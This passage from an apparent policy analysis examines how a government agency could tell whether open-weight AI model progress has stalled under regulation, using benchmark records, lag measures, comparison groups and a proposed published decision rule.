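These percentages apply to a single wait. If a record comes every three months on average, five years will include about 20 waits, and the chance that at least one lasts nine months is 64 percent. An agency that watches the series for years should therefore expect at least one false alarm.

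Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023. A rule that declares a stall after nine months without a new record would have declared closed models stalled that December, although no government had imposed a cap. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at launch, which made the next record harder to set. The long gap that followed was therefore weak evidence about the pace of research.

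Epoch AI's index may also show no new best open model because testing is slow. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so it may be in use for some time before it appears in the index.

### The pattern each rule should leave

The effects on open and closed models should depend on the rule. The table assumes that each rule works and covers the leading developers. Lag is the time since the best closed model was last no better than the current best open model, as measured by Epoch AI.

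| Cause | Best open score | Hosted models from the same developers | Best closed score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap on everyone | Rises to the level the cap allows, then flattens | The same | Flattens first | Shrinks |
| Training cap on closed leaders only | Keeps rising, perhaps more slowly after catching up | The same | Flattens | Shrinks to zero |
| Licence or ban on publication | Stops | Keep rising | Keeps rising | Grows by a month a month |
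| Checks that obstruct distillation | Slows for a time | Slow too | Keeps rising | Grows, then settles at a higher level |
| Tighter chip limits on open developers | Slows for as long as the limits hold | Slow too | Keeps rising | Keeps growing |
| Developers close models for commercial reasons | Slows or stops, one developer at a time | Keep rising | Keeps rising | Grows |
| Saturated benchmarks | Seems to flatten | Seem to flatten | Seems to flatten first | Seems to shrink |

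The hosted models in the third column help distinguish a limit on publication from a shortage of chips or training data. A laboratory that needs permission to publish its weights can keep improving the model on its own website, whereas a shortage of chips would slow its work on both hosted and open-weight models.

Some causes of a stall can't be distinguished by scores alone. A commercial decision to withhold weights looks much like a publication ban, and saturated benchmarks look like a cap on all developers. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence from outside the index, such as company statements or harder tests.

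#### How the lag can shrink during a stall

Suppose the best closed model scores 162, the best open model scores 157, and both scores rise by 15 points a year, so open models are four months behind. If a cap then stops every developer at 162, closed models stop improving at once and open models stop four months later, when they reach 162.

A year after the cap, open models have stalled. They have gained 5 points instead of 15, and none in the last eight months. But their lag has fallen from four months to zero, so it would also be true to report that they had caught up. Someone who watched only the lag would conclude that the cap had helped open models, when it had stopped their progress.

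In this example, the score gap shrinks gradually from 5 points to zero. The lag stays at four months until open models catch up, then drops to zero. It stays constant before that because open models are matching scores that closed models passed while still improving.

An agency has to say how it measures the lag, because other ways of counting would give a different answer. If the count starts from the first closed model with the same score, as yaroslavvb's does, an open model that reached 162 a year after the cap would show a lag of at least twelve months, even though no closed model was ahead of it.

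### Attributing a change to a rule

Finding a stall doesn't show that a rule caused it. To show that, the agency has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and it has to choose its method for the estimate before it sees the result.

#### A date fixed in advance

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power has three plausible starting dates: the day it was issued, the day it took effect, and the February deadline for existing suppliers. An analyst who tries all three and reports the one that fits best has up to a 14 percent chance of finding an effect that isn't there, instead of the usual 5 percent. The agency should name one date. It should also say how long it expects the effect to take, because a laboratory that loses its chips in February may already have a finished model to publish in March.

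#### A comparison group

The agency also needs, for comparison, an otherwise similar group that the rule doesn't affect. For a publication licence, that could be hosted models from the same laboratories. For chip limits on Chinese companies, it could be open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Thinking Machines and Nvidia in the United States.

Suppose the best score among Chinese open-weight models rose 12 points in the year before a chip rule and 4 in the year after, while the best score among American ones rose 10 points and then 8. Chinese progress slowed by 8 points a year and American progress by 2. If both would have slowed equally without the rule, the rule accounts for the other 6 points of the Chinese slowdown.

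That estimate would be very uncertain. Each group's change in progress depends on three scores, from the start, middle and end of the two years, and the middle one counts twice. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the change has a standard error of 1.5 × √6 ≈ 3.7 points, and the difference between the two groups' changes has a standard error of about 5.2. Only an effect of more than 10 points, close to a full year of normal progress, would be clearly distinguishable from noise. Fitting a trend to many models would reduce the error, but identifying the cause of a slowdown will usually take longer than detecting it.

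The rule can also affect the comparison group. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a rule that weakened Moonshot's models might slow American open developers too. The comparison would then understate the rule's effect.

#### Effects that begin early

Developers react to rules before those rules take effect. In July 2026, months before the November chip rule, Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that some American officials were pressing for trade blacklists and warnings against Chinese models. In October, China's draft licensing rules gave its laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rules became final.

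A rush to publish models before a rule takes effect can make progress appear to stall afterwards. If a laboratory publishes a model in November that it had planned for January, the gap before its next release will look two months longer than it otherwise would. An agency should therefore compare the period after the rule with one that ended before anyone expected the rule, and treat the months in between separately.

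#### Rival causes

If every leading model scores near full marks on a benchmark, the trend line can be flat even while the models are improving. A regulator can check for this by giving the leading models harder tests that their developers have not seen. If the models differ clearly on those, the flat line came from the old tests.

Chips can also run short without any new rule. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Computers that serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. If the next Kimi model came late, demand for K3 might explain the delay just as well as an export control would.

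A third rival explanation is that developers closed their models for commercial reasons. Meta published its Llama models for years, then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. According to @IT's summary, RedMonk suggests that some developers may have closed their models because nobody has found a reliable way to pay for open ones. A regulator can check whether a developer decided to close its models before the rule appeared, and whether developers the rule doesn't cover did the same.

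Even without any of these causes, the gap between open and closed models changes a good deal. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures showing that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by half a point that August, and by almost nothing in February 2025. The lead later grew to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved. A government that had adopted a rule in February 2025 could have credited the rule with that growth, although a gap so close to zero had little room to shrink.

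### What the Epoch index shows up to August 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published refitted scores for models released up to 13 August. The dataset doesn't show which models have public weights, but for the leading models that information is in Epoch's earlier data and the developers' release records. The table lists each open-weight model after DeepSeek-R1, which scored 139.7, that set a new high score among open-weight models. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open one.

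| Date | New open record | Score | Days since the last record | Best closed score | Score gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 142.0 | 128 | 147.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, updated | 144.8 | 58 | 147.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 66 | 150.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 38 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
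| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 25 | 153.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 57 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 70 | 158.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 13 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 57 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 30 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Open-weight models did not stall in this period. The longest gap was 128 days, and the best open score rose by about 12 points a year. But the release in the last row raised that estimate by a third. Up to GLM-5.2, the rate was about 9 points a year.

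The same data would have set off two false alarms. From July to December 2025, open models progressed slowly, setting three records but gaining less than 2 points. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was the first closed model to score above each of those records, so the lag was always measured from o3's release. The lag therefore grew by 4.2 months in 4.2 months, exactly as it would have if open models had stopped improving.

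The score gap then grew from 2.7 points in July 2025 to 10.5 in June 2026. The 7.7-point increase is well above the 5.7 points needed to distinguish a change from noise under the illustrative assumption. The gap probably did grow, but the best open score also rose by more than 7 points over the same months. Kimi K3 then halved the gap in 30 days.

July 2025 was also when the gap was smallest in the series. An analyst who starts from the smallest gap on record will nearly always find that it has grown, which is another reason to fix the starting date beforehand.

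### The last months of 2026

The Epoch data stop in August. The Artificial Analysis index is more current, but its tests changed again in September. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 in June. After the change, the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, avoids this problem by scoring every model on one frozen version, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. According to Gigazine's *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he counts the lag much as yaroslavvb did, dating each open model from the day its weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on this count, but would be 84 days behind if dated from its announcement.

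On 3 December 2026, the best open model in Raschka's series was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, and the best closed one was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Gigazine reports that the lag had reached 93 days by 3 December, which means the weights were published around 4 November. The lag grew by 29 days over those 29 days only because no better open model had appeared.

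The open record was thus a month old at the start of December. It had come at most 100 days after Kimi K3's weights. Records came every 77 days on average, and at that rate a wait of 100 days or more happens by chance about a quarter of the time. Developers were also still publishing weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that Thinking Machines released on 20 November.

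Mozilla found no sign of a stall either. It used METR's measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind in September and that the task length they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the straight-line projection of zero lag in spring 2025 was wrong, and this one is no more reliable.

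The cyber lag is harder to track. In October, Epoch AI's cyber index showed the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. That is near the top of the four-to-seven-month range AISI published in July, but the two organisations used different tests, so the later figure isn't evidence that the lag had grown.

This evidence can't yet show whether the November chip rule has had an effect. K3.1 Pro came out twelve days before the Commerce Department issued the rule, and Raschka's figures end two weeks after it took effect. The delays that unnamed sources described to Reuters may turn into a longer gap in releases in 2027, but the published scores don't show one so far, and they don't cover what the developers are keeping private.

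### A decision rule an agency could publish

An agency could commit to the following rule before any new limit takes effect. Its thresholds come from the open record since January 2025 and would need recalculating every year.

1. *Data.* The agency uses one broad index, with every model rescored in the same edition on the day of the decision, and one set of private tests chosen in advance. It dates each open model from the day anyone could download the weights.
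2. *Records.* A new open record counts only if it beats the last counted record by at least one point.
3. *Warning.* After six months without a counted record, the agency tests any open models that the index has missed. It also checks whether benchmarks are saturated and whether developers are withholding their best models.
4. *Finding of a stall.* The agency declares a stall after nine months without a counted record, or if the best open score has risen by less than 4 points in twelve months. The private tests must agree. In Epoch's scores since DeepSeek-R1, the smallest twelve-month rise was about 7 points.
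5. *Lag and score gap.* The agency publishes both, but neither counts as evidence for or against a stall.
6. *Withheld weights.* If open developers' hosted models have moved more than 5.7 points ahead of the best open model, the agency reports that developers are still improving their models but keeping the best ones private.
7. *Cause.* The agency attributes a stall to a rule only if it named the starting date, the comparison group and the expected pattern beforehand. The slowdown must have begun after that date and must be clearly larger than any in the comparison group, and the agency must have checked the rival causes. Otherwise it reports a stall of unknown cause.
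8. *Withdrawal.* The agency withdraws the finding when a new open model sets a counted record and the private tests confirm it.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro also holds the open-weight record on the agency's chosen index and no other open-weight model beats it, the warning would be due in early May 2027 and the finding of a stall in early August.
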